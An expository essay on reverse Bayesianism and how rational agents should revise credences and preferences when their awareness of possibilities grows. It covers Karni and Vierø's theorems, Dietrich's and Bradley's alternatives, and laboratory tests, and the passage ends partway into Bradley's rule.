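# Reverse Bayesianism and how preferences over propositions change when awareness grows

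## Agents whose set of possibilities grows

Bayesian decision theory describes how a rational agent should believe, value and choose under uncertainty. It represents her by a set of possibilities, a number for how probable she thinks each one is, and a number for how good she would find it. Bayesians have a well-developed rule for changing the probabilities when she gets evidence. They have no agreed rule for what philosophers and economists call awareness growth, where the set of possibilities gets larger because she thinks of something she had never considered. The best-known proposal is reverse Bayesianism, on which the old possibilities keep their relative probabilities when new ones are added.

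*Beyond Uncertainty*, by the philosophers Steele and Stefánsson, gives a historical example. Iceland got its first hydropower plant in 1904, when coal was Europe's most common source of energy and some thought importing it was a workable alternative. The decision-makers were unaware of global warming, as opposed to having considered it and judged it unlikely. They therefore missed one of the best reasons for choosing hydropower.

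An agent can be unaware of something even if she has the concept of it. Steele and Stefánsson count her as aware of a possibility only if she could factor it into the decision at hand without gathering more evidence or reflecting further. Someone who compares careers and forgets to think about her health is unaware of that consideration for the moment, though she knows what illness is. Steele and Stefánsson define unawareness this broadly because they are interested in decisions, and a forgotten possibility is left out of a decision just as an inconceivable one is.

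### Propositions, credence and desirability

Steele and Stefánsson's *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* gives the example of a woman deciding whether to go to her local cinema, which shows one international film each evening. She can't find out which film is on without going there. She thinks it will be in French or German, and that it will be a thriller or a comedy.

A proposition is something that is true or false, such as "the film is a thriller". The propositions the agent has opinions about form an algebra, which is a set that contains a tautology (a proposition that cannot be false) and a contradiction, and contains "not A", "A and B" and "A or B" whenever it contains A and B. The most specific possibilities she distinguishes are the French thriller, the French comedy, the German thriller and the German comedy. Each proposition in the algebra corresponds to a subset of these four,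 so there are sixteen propositions. "The film is a thriller" corresponds to the two thrillers, and the tautology corresponds to all four possibilities.

Her credence P(A) is her degree of belief in A. Bayesians require credences to be probabilities, meaning that they lie between 0 and 1, the tautology gets 1, the contradiction gets 0, and the credence in "A or B" is the sum of the two credences when A and B are incompatible. One common argument for this treats credences as betting odds. If the odds break these rules, someone can offer her a set of bets that are each acceptable to her but together guarantee her a loss.

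Her desirability V(A) is how good she would find the news that A is true. The notion comes from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's book *The Logic of Decision*, though it was the statistician Leonard Savage who suggested the reading in terms of news, according to *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015). Jeffrey's central rule makes the desirability of a proposition an average over the ways in which it could be true:

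V(A) = V(A and B)·P(B given A) + V(A and not-B)·P(not-B given A)

Here P(B given A) is P(A and B) divided by P(A), so the rule applies only where P(A) is above 0. For instance, how much she would welcome the news that the film is French depends on how much she would like a French thriller and a French comedy, and on how likely each is if the film is French.

The numbers in this example are illustrative and not Steele and Stefánsson's. Suppose thriller and comedy each have credence 0.5, and an evening with a thriller is worth 6 to her and an evening with a comedy 2, whatever the language. The visit is then worth 0.5·6 + 0.5·2 = 4.

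Jeffrey sets the desirability of the tautology at 0 because a proposition that was never in doubt is no news. In the example the tautology is "the film is a thriller or a comedy", and if she hears only that, she expects the average evening, worth 4. Relative to that average, the news that the film is a thriller has desirability +2 and the news that it is a comedy has −2. The averaging rule still holds, since 0.5·2 + 0.5·(−2) = 0.

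Under this normalisation, a change in credence alone can change desirabilities. Suppose her credence in a thriller rises to 0.75. The visit is now worth 0.75·6 + 0.25·2 = 5, and the normalised desirabilities become +1 for a thriller and −3 for a comedy. Her tastes have not changed, and the gap between the two genres is still 4, but the zero point has moved. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* derives the general result from the averaging rule: as the credence in a proposition approaches 1, its desirability approaches that of the tautology, so nobody can, in Jeffrey's sense, desire what she already believes for certain. Schwarz points out in *A note on the scaling of desirability* that the desirability of "A or B" rises when the agent finds that the one she prefers is the more likely of the two. Any event that changes the probabilities, including awareness growth, can therefore change desirabilities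 too.

### Acts and propositions as objects of preference

Decision theorists usually derive an agent's credences and values from her preferences. They prove that if her preferences satisfy certain axioms, some credence function and value function represent her as maximising expected value. Savage proved such a result for his own theory, and Ethan Bolker proved one for Jeffrey's. The two theories differ over what preferences rank.

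In Savage's theory, agents rank acts. An act is a function that assigns an outcome, which the agent cares about, to every state of the world, which she is uncertain about and cannot control. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, going for a stroll without an umbrella assigns "miserable wet stroll" to rain and "very comfortable stroll" to no rain. The value of an act f is the sum, over the states s, of u(f(s))·P(s), where u measures how much she values outcomes and P(s) is the probability she gives to s. Savage's theorem derives a unique probability function from her preferences, but it requires preferences over all functions from states to outcomes, including acts nobody could perform, such as one that produces a miserable wet stroll whether or not it rains.

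Bradley (2015), in *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, objects that this framework is hard to apply to agents like us. It requires that each act yield a definite outcome in each state, that the value of an outcome not depend on the state in which it occurs, and that the choice of act not affect how probable the states are. In his example of health insurance, an income may be worth more to someone who is ill, because she has to pay for help she would not otherwise need, and someone with insurance may take less care of her health. One can redescribe the states and outcomes until the conditions hold, but the descriptions then become far more detailed than any a real decision-maker has in mind.

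In Jeffrey's theory, beliefs, desires and preferences are all attitudes to propositions, and an act is a proposition that the agent can make true at will. Going to the cinema and the film's being a thriller therefore belong to the same ranking, which compares them by how welcome each would be as news. To evaluate an act, the agent needs only probabilities for what might follow if she performs it, not knowledge of what it would lead to in every state. However, a ranking of propositions generally determines her probabilities less precisely than a ranking of Savage's acts does.

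The problem of awareness growth depends on the framework. A Savage-style agent with two states and two outcomes ranks four acts. If she notices a third outcome, she has nine to rank, even before considering whether there are further states. A Jeffrey-style agent has to extend her attitudes to propositions that were not in her algebra. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø, who named reverse Bayesianism, work with preferences over acts, whereas Bradley follows Jeffrey, as do Steele and Stefánsson.

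### Conditionalisation and where it stops

The standard Bayesian rule for learning is conditionalisation. When an agent with credences P learns A and nothing stronger, her new credence in any proposition B should be P_A(B) = P(B given A), provided P(A) is above 0.

Steele and Stefánsson split the rule into two principles that are jointly equivalent to it:

- Certainty: P_A(A) = 1.
- Rigidity: P_A(B given A) = P(B given A).

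The equivalence is quick to check. By certainty, the possibilities in which A is false now have credence 0, so P_A(B) equals P_A(B given A), which by rigidity equals the old P(B given A). Rigidity thus keeps the relative likelihoods of the possibilities within A unchanged. If the agent thought the film was twice as likely to be a German thriller as a French one, she should still think so after learning that it is a thriller.

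People often learn something without becoming certain of it, as when our cinema-goer glimpses a poster in bad light and comes to give "thriller" a credence of 0.8. Jeffrey's generalisation of the rule handles such cases by dropping certainty and keeping rigidity. Her credence that the film is French becomes 0.8 times her old credence in French given thriller, plus 0.2 times her old credence in French given comedy. Most of those looking for a rule for awareness growth hope to find a counterpart of rigidity.

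Conditionalisation cannot determine an agent's new credences when she becomes aware of a new possibility. Suppose that she is certain of "X or Y" because X and Y are the only possibilities she has thought of, and that she then notices Z, which is incompatible with both. Z was not in her algebra, so she has no old value for P(Z given E), whatever the evidence E, and conditionalisation requires that value.

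Adding a new possibility Z to an agent's old algebra after the fact does not let her come to believe it by updating. The credences of incompatible propositions cannot add up to more than 1, and "X or Y" already has credence 1, so P(Z) = 0. For any evidence E with positive credence, "Z and E" cannot be more probable than Z, so P(Z given E) = 0/P(E) = 0. The same holds for every later piece of evidence. Jeffrey's generalisation of conditionalisation also leaves Z at 0, because it takes a weighted average of conditional credences that are all 0. The agent cannot conditionalise on Z itself either, since that would mean dividing by P(Z). An agent who had thought only of thrillers and comedies would therefore still give dramas probability 0 after seeing a poster for one.

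The two kinds of change also differ in whether an agent can plan for them. Some Bayesians read conditionalisation as a norm for plans, on which an agent should, at any one time, plan to conditionalise on A if she learns A. She can make such a plan for learning that the film is a thriller, but not for becoming aware of dramas, because in making it she would already have thought of them. Steele and Stefánsson therefore look for a norm on the actual change from old credences to new ones. For readers who doubt that rationality imposes any requirements across time, they offer a weaker reading, on which the rule only describes what it is for an agent's credences to remain stable.

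### Expansion and refinement

Awareness can grow in two ways, which Steele and Stefánsson illustrate with the same example. The cinema-goer may realise that the film could be a drama. Or she may realise that, because her French and German are poor, her enjoyment will depend on whether the film's language is difficult.

| State of awareness | Possibilities she considers | Number |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | French thriller, French comedy, German thriller, German comedy | 4 |
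| After thinking of drama (expansion) | The same four, plus French drama and German drama | 6 |
| After thinking of language difficulty (refinement) | Each of the original four in a high-difficulty and a low-difficulty version | 8 |

Expansion adds possibilities that are incompatible with all the old ones, while refinement splits old possibilities into finer ones. Refinement need not split every old possibility. If she thought that only French films vary in difficulty, the German possibilities would stay whole. Expansion and refinement can happen together, as when she thinks of dramas and of language difficulty at once.

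To define awareness growth more exactly, Steele and Stefánsson start from basic propositions, which are simple statements without "not", "and" or "or". In the example these are "French", "German", "thriller" and "comedy". A possibility assigns true or false to each of them, and the agent discards any assignment she regards as inconsistent, such as one on which the film is both French and German. The length of a possibility is the number of basic propositions true in it. When the number of possibilities increases, the growth is a pure expansion if none gets longer and a pure refinement if at least some do. The French drama has length 2, like the earlier French thriller, but the French thriller with difficult language has length 3. *Beyond Uncertainty* adds that a pure refinement leaves none of the old possibilities in place. That condition seems too strong, since it would exclude the partial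 refinements the book itself uses as examples.

The two kinds of growth affect her old attitudes differently. Before she thinks of dramas, "thriller or comedy" is a tautology for her, with credence 1 and desirability 0. Afterwards it is an ordinary proposition that could be false. Refinement doesn't overturn any such certainty, but her old attitudes don't determine how to divide her credence in "thriller" between "thriller with difficult language" and "thriller with easy language".

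Some philosophers treat every case of awareness growth as refinement, including apparent expansion. On their view, a sensible agent always reserves some credence for a catch-all proposition meaning "something I have not thought of". When she becomes aware of dramas, the catch-all splits into "drama" and "something else again". Steele and Stefánsson doubt that this works in general, because many agents don't suspect that they are missing anything. They also doubt that an agent could understand the catch-all, because to grasp "all the other ways the world might be" she would need some idea of the whole from which to subtract the possibilities she knows. They do accept a more modest placeholder for an agent who expects to think of something new. Even with the full catch-all, conditionalisation does not determine how much of its credence should go to "drama", since the agent had no earlier credence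 in that proposition.

Suppose that our cinema-goer thinks of dramas and gives them some credence d above 0. Her credences in thriller and comedy must now add up to 1 − d, so they cannot both stay at 0.5. If she keeps them equal, and thrillers and comedies are still worth 6 and 2 to her, the visit is worth 4 + d(w − 4), where w is what a drama is worth. Unless w is 4, the zero of her desirability scale has moved, and the old values of +2 and −2 change too. If she thought of language difficulty instead, she could keep every old number, but she might also wonder whether a thriller that she can barely follow is worth 6. The laws of probability and the averaging rule do not determine, in either case, which of her old attitudes should survive: the credences themselves, their ratios, the values of 6 and 2, the gap between them, or only the preference for thrillers over comedies.

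## Karni and Vierø's reverse Bayesianism in preferences over acts

Karni and Vierø hold that when an agent's awareness grows, she should keep her utilities for the consequences she already knew about and the ratios between her old probabilities. They derive both results from conditions on her preferences over acts, so anyone who dislikes a result can look for the condition responsible. They set out the theory in a 2010 working paper, *Reverse Bayesianism*, which the *American Economic Review* published under the same title in 2013.

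### States built from acts and consequences

Savage took the set of states as given. That makes it hard to model discoveries, because people usually discover things like diseases and machines rather than states. Karni and Vierø therefore construct the states from the acts the agent thinks she can perform and the consequences she thinks they can have. A state is a function that assigns one consequence to every act, so if she knew which state obtained, she would know what each act would lead to.

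Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues (2022) illustrate the model with a pharmaceutical company choosing between two research programmes in *Reverse Bayesianism*, a paper on laboratory tests of the rule. Each programme, Alpha or Beta, will either produce a drug for the target disease or fail. With m acts and n consequences there are nᵐ states, so this example has 2² = 4. The probabilities below are made up.

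| | s1 | s2 | s3 | s4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | failure | drug | failure | drug |
| Beta | failure | failure | drug | drug |
| Probability | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Alpha produces the drug in s2 and s4, which have a total probability of 0.4, and Beta produces it in s3 and s4, which have a total probability of 0.3. The company's director therefore prefers Alpha.

Karni and Vierø also let her rank many acts besides the two she can perform. A conceivable act, as they call it, assigns to each state a lottery over the consequences, with a known chance of each one. One such act yields the drug for certain in s3 and a 50 per cent chance of it in every other state. Nobody could perform this act, as with some of Savage's, but it helps to reveal how probable she thinks each state is, which one can work out by comparing bets on the states with lotteries whose chances she knows.

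Adding an act that the agent could really perform creates new states, because the old states don't specify what it would lead to. A merely conceivable act is a list of what she would get in each state she already has, so adding one creates no new states.

### Three kinds of discovery

When the agent learns of a new consequence, every act might now lead to it. One of Karni and Vierø's historical examples is syphilis, a consequence of sex that Europeans had not considered before the voyages to the New World, though they knew about venereal disease. Suppose our director realises that a programme might produce a drug for a different disease. Each programme can now end in three ways, which gives 3² = 9 states. Four are the original states, and in the other five Alpha, Beta or both produce the new drug.

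When the director learns of a new act, the consequences stay the same, but each state must now assign a consequence to one more act. Fermi's artificial chain reaction of 1942, for example, gave people a new way to produce electricity and explosions, which they already knew. If she learns of a third programme, Gamma, there are 2³ = 8 states. The old state s1, in which Alpha and Beta fail, splits into one in which Gamma also fails and one in which Gamma succeeds. Karni and Vierø write E(s) for the set of new states into which an old state s splits.

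By Steele and Stefánsson's test of length, discovering a new consequence is an expansion, because each state still has two entries. Discovering Gamma is a refinement, because it gives each state a third entry.

The agent can also discover a link between an act and a consequence that she already knew. During the French attempt to build the Panama Canal, hospital doctors stood the legs of the beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, and the mosquitoes that carried yellow fever bred in the water. The doctors knew about the bowls and the fever, but they did not think that the bowls could spread it. In the model, such an agent's list of states includes those in which the act leads to the consequence, but she treats them as null, meaning that she doesn't care what she would get in them. For an expected utility maximiser, the null states are those with probability 0. Karni and Vierø call the set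 of all other states the feasible state space.

Discovering a link between an act and a consequence isn't awareness growth in the sense used here, since the agent's algebra already contained the possibility and she had ruled it out. Karni and Vierø treat it alongside the other discoveries because conditionalisation fails for it too.

### The conditions on preferences

The notation f ≽ g means that the agent likes f at least as much as g before the discovery, and f ≽+ g means that she does afterwards. At each level of awareness, Karni and Vierø impose the standard conditions that Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann gave in 1963 for expected utility with lotteries whose probabilities are known. The agent can rank any two acts, and her ranking is transitive. Mixing two acts with the same third act, in the same proportion, does not change which of them she prefers. No act is so good or bad that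 any chance of it, however small, would decide her choice. If she prefers one lottery to another, she also prefers to have it in any live state, other things being equal (monotonicity). She is not indifferent between all acts.

An agent who meets these conditions maximises expected utility. Her ranking determines her probabilities uniquely, and it determines her utilities once we choose a zero and a unit, much as for a temperature scale. She therefore has P and u before the discovery and P+ and u+ after it, but so far nothing connects the two pairs. Karni and Vierø connect them with these conditions:

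- **Invariant risk preferences.** For all lotteries p and q over consequences known both before and after, p ≽ q if and only if p ≽+ q.
- **Awareness consistency**, for new consequences. Take any old acts f and g. Let f′ and g′ yield the same as f and g respectively in the old live states, and let f′ and g′ yield the same as each other in all the other live states. Then f ≽ g if and only if f′ ≽+ g′.
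- **Projection consistency**, for new acts. Suppose that two old acts differ only in the states s and s′. Her ranking of them is the same as her ranking of two new acts that differ in the same way on E(s) and E(s′) and agree elsewhere.

For new links, a variant of awareness consistency refers to the newly live states instead of the newly conceived ones. All these conditions resemble Savage's sure-thing principle, according to which a choice between two acts should depend only on the states in which they differ. For example, the director who thinks of the other drug should rank two bets as she did before if both give her the same thing in each of the five new states.

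### What the theorem establishes

For a new consequence, Karni and Vierø prove that an agent satisfies the conditions at both levels of awareness, together with invariant risk preferences and awareness consistency, exactly when she maximises expected utility at both levels and

- u+(c) = u(c) for every old consequence c, with a suitable choice of zero and unit;
- P+(s)/P+(s′) = P(s)/P(s′) for all old live states s and s′.

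The proof derives the two equations from different conditions. By invariant risk preferences, u and u+ represent the same ranking of lotteries over old consequences. They can therefore differ only in their zero and unit on those consequences, so u+ = b·u + a for some b > 0, and we can rescale u+ to equal u there. This leaves the utility of the new consequence on that scale unrestricted.

The ratios come from awareness consistency. Let T* be the old domain, the event that one of the old live states obtains. Since f′ and g′ agree outside T*, the terms for the new states cancel when we compare their expected utilities. Her new ranking of f′ and g′ therefore depends only on the sums of U(f(s))·P+(s) and U(g(s))·P+(s) over the states in T*, where U(f(s)) is the expected utility of the lottery that f yields in s. By awareness consistency this has to match her old ranking of f and g, which depends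 on the same sums with P instead of P+. Only one probability function can represent the ranking, so

P(s) = P+(s)/P+(T*) for every old live state s.

The right-hand side is P+(s given T*). So if she conditionalised her new probabilities on the old domain, she would get her old ones back, which is why Karni and Vierø call the rule reverse Bayesianism.

The director's bets illustrate the result. Let failure have utility 0 and the drug utility 1. One bet yields a 75 per cent chance of the drug in s1 and failure elsewhere. Another yields the drug for certain in s2 and failure elsewhere. Their expected utilities are 0.4·0.75 = 0.3 and 0.3·1 = 0.3, so she is indifferent. After she thinks of the other drug, she must still be indifferent if both bets yield failure in the five new states. That requires 0.75·P+(s1) = P+(s2), so s1 must remain four-thirds as probable as s2.

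One of the two linking conditions is unnecessary. Dominiak and Tserenjigmid (2018), in *Belief consistency and invariant risk preferences*, proved that invariant risk preferences follows from awareness consistency and the conditions for expected utility. Suppose act f yields the lottery p in every old state and act g yields the lottery q in every old state. By awareness consistency, an agent prefers f to g if and only if she later prefers p on the old domain to q on the old domain, with the same results in the new states. By monotonicity, she has that later preference if and only if she then prefers p to q outright. So someone who thinks that a discovery can rightly change how an agent values the old consequences cannot reject invariant risk preferences alone. He must also reject awareness consistency or one of the expected-utility conditions. Monotonicity is a natural candidate, because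 it makes the agent's ranking of lotteries the same in every live state.

### The same probabilities under expansion and refinement

Suppose the director gives the five new states a total probability of 0.2. The old states then share the remaining 0.8, so each loses a fifth of its probability. If she discovers the new act Gamma instead, no old state loses probability. For new acts, the theorem keeps the ratios between the probabilities of the events E(s) the same as those between the old states. Since these events cover all the new possibilities, each E(s) must have the same probability as s.

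| Old state | Before | After a new consequence | After a new act (Gamma fails + Gamma succeeds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.25 + 0.15 = 0.4 |
| s2 | 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.3 |
| s3 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.12 + 0.08 = 0.2 |
| s4 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.04 + 0.06 = 0.1 |
| States with the other drug | none | 0.2 in total | none |

The theory does not determine how each old state's probability divides between Gamma's failure and success. It allows any division that preserves the totals, including one that makes Gamma certain to fail.

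A new act cannot change her ranking of the old ones, because Alpha still has a 0.4 chance of producing the drug and Beta a 0.3 chance, whatever she thinks of Gamma. Learning of a new consequence can change the ranking even if she obeys the rule. Suppose she thinks that only Beta could yield the other drug, and assigns the whole 0.2 to the state in which Beta does so and Alpha fails. Alpha's expected utility is now 0.24 + 0.08 = 0.32, and Beta's is 0.16 + 0.08 + 0.2w, where w is the utility of the other drug. She should switch to Beta if w is above 0.4. Conditional on the old domain, she still prefers Alpha, whose expected utility there is 0.4 compared with Beta's 0.3.

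Karni and Vierø's rule doesn't predict the 0.2, and it would be just as consistent with 0.001 or 0.99. They admit that this may look like a serious limitation, but reply that ordinary Bayesianism has the same one, since it specifies how an agent should revise her prior but not what prior she should have. On their theory, one must elicit the probabilities of the new states from her new preferences, as Savage elicited the prior. The comparison is fair for a single discovery, but a Bayesian needs only one prior to respond to any amount of evidence, whereas an agent in this model needs a new probability that the rule doesn't determine after each new consequence. The rule fixes only the ranking conditional on the old states, and for choices like the one between Alpha and Beta, the probabilities of the new states may matter more than that ranking.

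A person may start with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 for the only two live states. If she discovers a new link that makes other states live, and gives those states 0.25 in total, the probabilities of the old two fall to 0.45 and 0.30. If she later learns that the link does not exist, conditionalisation restores 0.6 and 0.4. Karni and Vierø's theorem covers both directions, so a person who wrongly accepts a link and then rejects it returns to her original probabilities.

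### Dropping expected utility

Many experiments have found that people do not maximise expected utility. Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Probabilistic Sophistication and Reverse Bayesianism*, a working paper revised in 2015, show that the rule for probabilities does not depend on their doing so. They assume only that the agent is probabilistically sophisticated, meaning that she has definite probabilities for the states, uses them to turn each act into a lottery over consequences, and ranks the lotteries in some way that always favours better chances of better consequences.

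The old consistency condition is too strong under this weaker assumption, so Karni and Vierø replace it with one that applies to fewer acts. Take a bet that yields the best old consequence in state s and the worst in the other old states, and a lottery that yields the best with a known chance η and the worst otherwise. If the agent prefers the bet to the lottery before the discovery, she should still prefer it afterwards, provided that the bet yields that same lottery in the new states. This is enough to give P(s) = P+(s)/P+(T*) again.

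Such an agent can reverse a preference in a way that the original theory forbids. In Karni and Vierø's example, f gives a middling consequence for certain, while g gives either the best or the worst. Suppose the consequences are €100, €40 and nothing, and g has an even chance of €100. She chooses f, partly because it spares her any disappointment. She then discovers a new state, with probability 0.8, in which both acts yield nothing. Now f gives her €40 with probability 0.2 and g gives her €100 with probability 0.1. Since f no longer protects her from disappointment, she switches to g for the chance of €100. A probabilistically sophisticated agent could switch like this while her probabilities kept their ratios, but an expected-utility maximiser could not, because the new state contributes the same amount to both acts.

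The result makes reverse Bayesianism more secure as a rule about belief but less informative about choice, since an agent can follow the rule exactly and still change how they rank old acts within the old domain.

### Discoveries that rule out old states

The original theory assumes that every live state remains live when the agent discovers a new consequence. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) drop this assumption in *Reverse Bayesianism*, since a discovery may show that something she thought possible is impossible. They mention the Michelson–Morley experiment, which compared the speed of light in perpendicular directions and did not find the difference that the theory of the aether predicted. Physicists had to consider an unexpected result and give up states in which light behaved as they had expected.

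In their more everyday example, an injured athlete is deciding whether to take a painkiller. He knows of two consequences: competing next month, or competing next year but not next month. He is certain that without the drug he will compete next year, and thinks he has an even chance of competing next month if he takes it. Two states are nonnull, each with probability 0.5. He then learns that the drug is highly addictive, and that if he takes it, he won't compete next month and may never compete again. Never competing again is a new consequence. The state in which the drug lets him compete next month is now null, and the nonnull states are the one in which he competes next year whether or not he takes the drug and a new one in which the drug ends his career.

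Karni and colleagues weaken awareness consistency so that it applies only to acts that agree outside the states the agent considers possible both before and after her awareness grows. The resulting theorem preserves the ratios between the probabilities of those states. Without this restriction, the condition would give the wrong answer for an agent who had preferred an act only because of its results in a state she now knows to be impossible. In the athlete's case, only one of the two old states survives, so there is no ratio to preserve and the rule does not constrain his new probabilities.

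The model allows an old state's probability to drop to 0 but doesn't allow the state to become merely less likely relative to the others. Karni and colleagues defend this by arguing that evidence can refute a hypothesis but can at most support one, so an agent may reasonably discard a state that the evidence falsifies and otherwise keep her relative beliefs. I think most Bayesians would find this defence weak, because evidence often makes hypotheses less likely without refuting them.

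The athlete might have learned that addiction makes a return next month unlikely, with a chance of, say, one in ten. He would then have to add the new consequence and then conditionalise on the medical evidence. Karni and colleagues discuss such a two-step procedure for states whose probability drops to 0. They note that the final probabilities can be the same but that the timing can matter, since an athlete who has to decide after the first step but before the second may still take the drug. Steele and Stefánsson's counterexamples to the rule use discoveries that, like this one, bear on the old possibilities.

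### Outcomes that can split

In Karni and Vierø's model, a state can split but a consequence cannot. When the cinema-goer realises that she may barely follow a French thriller, an outcome she cares about splits, and their model cannot directly represent this. Dietrich (2018), in *Savage's Theorem Under Changing Awareness*, allows outcomes to split as well. He starts from a set of objective states and a set of objective outcomes, as an omniscient observer would describe them. At any time, the agent's own states and outcomes are groups of these. Her awareness of states, outcomes or both can be limited because her groups are too coarse or because they leave something out. In his example, a planner choosing a site for a nuclear power plant may fail to think of a tsunami at all, or may think of one without distinguishing the directions from which it could come.

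Dietrich gives six axioms on preferences and proves that they hold exactly when the agent maximises expected utility in every state of awareness and revises by three rules:

- The utilities of the outcomes that a change leaves intact undergo a positive affine transformation, u+(x) = b·u(x) + a with b above 0.
- The probabilities of the events that a change leaves intact all change in the same proportion.
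- Enough events have probabilities that never change, and these play the part of objective chances.

The rule for probabilities is the counterpart of reverse Bayesianism. The rule for utilities is weaker than Karni and Vierø's result, which uses a single utility scale at every level of awareness. Dietrich finds that in general no choice of scales keeps the utilities of intact outcomes the same across all changes of awareness. How much the rule preserves depends on how many outcomes stay intact. If three do, with utilities 0, 1 and 3, the second gap must remain twice as large as the first. If only two do, only their order must stay the same. When "an evening with a thriller" splits into an evening she can follow and one she can't, that outcome is no longer intact, so the rule does not apply to it.

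Dietrich follows Savage in doing without the lotteries with known chances that Karni and Vierø include in the agent's preferences from the start, so he needs the third rule. He also allows infinitely many states, and his theorem reduces to Savage's when awareness never changes. However, he has to assume a fixed set of objective states and outcomes behind the agent's changing ones, which Karni and Vierø avoid by building the states from the acts and consequences she knows of.

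### Laboratory tests

Becker and colleagues ran two experiments to see whether people follow the rule. In the first, 344 participants in Heidelberg and Karlsruhe watched 20 draws with replacement from an urn. It held 24 balls worth 80 tokens and 36 worth 190, but the participants did not know the numbers. They then estimated the probability of each prize and named the lowest price at which they would sell a draw. The experimenters then brought out a second urn, drew a ball from it that showed a new prize, and emptied its 15 balls into the first urn. The participants estimated the probabilities and named a price again. The experimenters paid them using a method Karni had devised, which makes honest estimates the most profitable.

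The true chances of the old prizes were 0.4 and 0.6 before the change and 0.32 and 0.48 after it, so their ratio stayed at two to three. The new prize was worth 15 tokens for some groups and 375 for others. In half the design, participants got no warning and were told that the first urn held exactly two prizes. In the other half, they were warned that new balls might be added at any time.

The participants lowered their estimates for the old prizes, and the average change in the ratio between these estimates was small in all four groups, at most about 0.04. A statistical test detected a systematic change only in the group that had a warning and a high new prize, where 61 of 100 participants moved the ratio in one direction and 29 in the other, though mostly by very little. In every group, a Bayesian analysis favoured no average change, by a factor of between about 7 and 16. However, only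 68 of the 343 participants whose ratios the experimenters could compare kept theirs exactly constant, and most of the others raised or lowered theirs slightly.

Few participants assigned any probability to prizes they had not seen. Before the second urn appeared, 182 of the 193 who had received the warning gave the known prizes probabilities that added up to exactly 1. After a low new prize, 16 of 93 left some probability for further unseen prizes. The warning did raise selling prices. Participants who received it asked for about 135 to 138 tokens for a draw from the original urn, compared with 110 without it. Becker and colleagues interpret this as hope outweighing fear, but add that people often set high selling prices for very uncertain prospects.

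In the second experiment, 174 participants at Warwick each drew 30 marbles with replacement from each of four virtual urns. The experimenters had planned for 300 participants, but the pandemic prevented this. Every urn held 100 marbles in two, three or four colours, and the participants did not know which colours to expect. After each draw they estimated how many marbles were of each colour they had seen, and how many were of colours they had not seen. The experimenters compared the ratios between known colours just before and just after a new colour appeared. Two of the nine comparisons showed a significant change, but none did after correcting for the number of tests. Many participants had left their old estimates alone, which a button on the screen made easy. In neither experiment did people who scored higher on a reasoning test follow the rule more closely.

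Neither experiment tests the rule very hard. In the first, participants could see that nobody had removed any balls, so the old ratio was still correct. In the second, they were estimating the number of unseen colours all along, so they had something like the catch-all of the previous section. An ordinary Bayesian with many common priors would also keep the ratio of red to blue marbles when she draws a green one, because the green marble is no evidence about that ratio. The experiments therefore show that people keep sensible ratios when surprised, which they might well not have done, given how often they violate Bayes's rule. But the experiments do little to distinguish reverse Bayesianism from conditionalising on a larger set of possibilities.

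In the later version of the study, *Revising beliefs in light of unforeseen events*, Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues (2025) found a limit to this result. Participants still followed the rule when the new world contained parts of the old one. But when a regime change was possible, so that the old relationships might no longer hold, they eventually replaced their whole model of the old world.

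## Bradley's rule for extending credences and desirabilities to new propositions

Karni and Vierø derive reverse Bayesianism from conditions on how an agent ranks acts. Bradley reaches much the same rule for credences from a general view about how people should change their minds. Like Jeffrey, he works with attitudes to propositions, so his view applies to an agent's desirabilities for the old propositions as well as her credences in them.

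In *Changing Your Mind*, a chapter of *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, Bradley (2017) distinguishes revising opinions from forming new ones, suspending old ones, extending attitudes to a larger domain on becoming aware of something, and restricting them to a smaller one on forgetting. He argues that the classical Bayesian models deal adequately only with revision, because they assume an agent who already has an opinion about everything. When revising, he holds, a person should respond to her evidence and otherwise change her attitudes conservatively, and he derives both conditionalisation and Jeffrey's generalisation from this. His rule for growing awareness applies the same idea when the set of propositions gets larger.

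### Speedy, Steady and a third horse

Bradley (2022), in *Attitudes, deliberation and decisions*, illustrates the rule with a horse race. A punter doesn't realise that more than two horses can enter, and she has gone to some trouble to work out how likely Speedy and Steady are to win. At the last minute someone tells her about a third horse, of which she knows nothing. Bradley applies three principles to her new credences:

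- **Success.** She should now include the third horse's running, and its winning, among the possibilities she considers.
- **Consistency.** Her new credences should be consistent with each other.
- **Conservatism.** She shouldn't revise any aspect of her credences that her discovery gives her no reason to revise.

Suppose she gave Speedy 0.6 and Steady 0.4, and now gives the third horse 0.1. Consistency requires the credences for the other two to sum to 0.9, which allows 0.3 for Speedy and 0.6 for Steady as well as 0.54 and 0.36. Conservatism excludes 0.3 and 0.6, because she would be changing her mind about which of the two is more likely to win without having learned anything about either.

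To get constant ratios from conservatism, Bradley adds the premise that merely learning of a new possibility doesn't change the balance of reasons for and against the old ones. The punter could also be conservative by preserving the difference of 0.2 between the horses rather than their ratio. She would take 0.05 from each, leaving Speedy at 0.55 and Steady at 0.35. But if the third horse then dropped out and she conditionalised on that, her credence in Speedy would be 0.55/0.9, or about 0.61, instead of the original 0.6. Her opinion of the two horses would have changed although she had learned nothing about them. If she had given the third horse 0.9, the same method would have left Steady with a credence below 0. Preserving the ratio avoids both problems.

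Bradley qualifies the rule in two ways. Some horses may run differently in a larger field, and a punter who knows this has gained information about Speedy and Steady as well as awareness of a rival, so her ratios may change. He also accepts that thinking of a new possibility can lead to further inquiry or inference that changes the old ratios, but he would model that as a separate, later step and apply the rule only to the initial response. Steele and Stefánsson doubt that one can separate the two steps.

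It is unclear how many real cases are as simple as the horse race. Bradley distinguishes four layers of awareness. A person is attending to some possibilities. She has a view on others without thinking about them, such as whether there is milk in her fridge. She could easily form a view on others but hasn't, such as whether most people in Kathmandu keep milk in theirs. She cannot conceive of the rest, as an ancient Egyptian could not have conceived of a smartphone. Bradley suggests that "unawareness" should perhaps apply only to the last layer. Someone who has merely overlooked a possibility often knows things that connect it with the old ones, so she will seldom make the initial response without also making some inferences. The rule is easiest to accept when she knows nothing about the new possibility except that it exists.

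### From conditional credences to ratios

Let T* again be the old domain, which in the race is "Speedy or Steady wins". Bradley's requirement on credences, awareness rigidity, is that for every old proposition A

P+(A given T*) = P(A).

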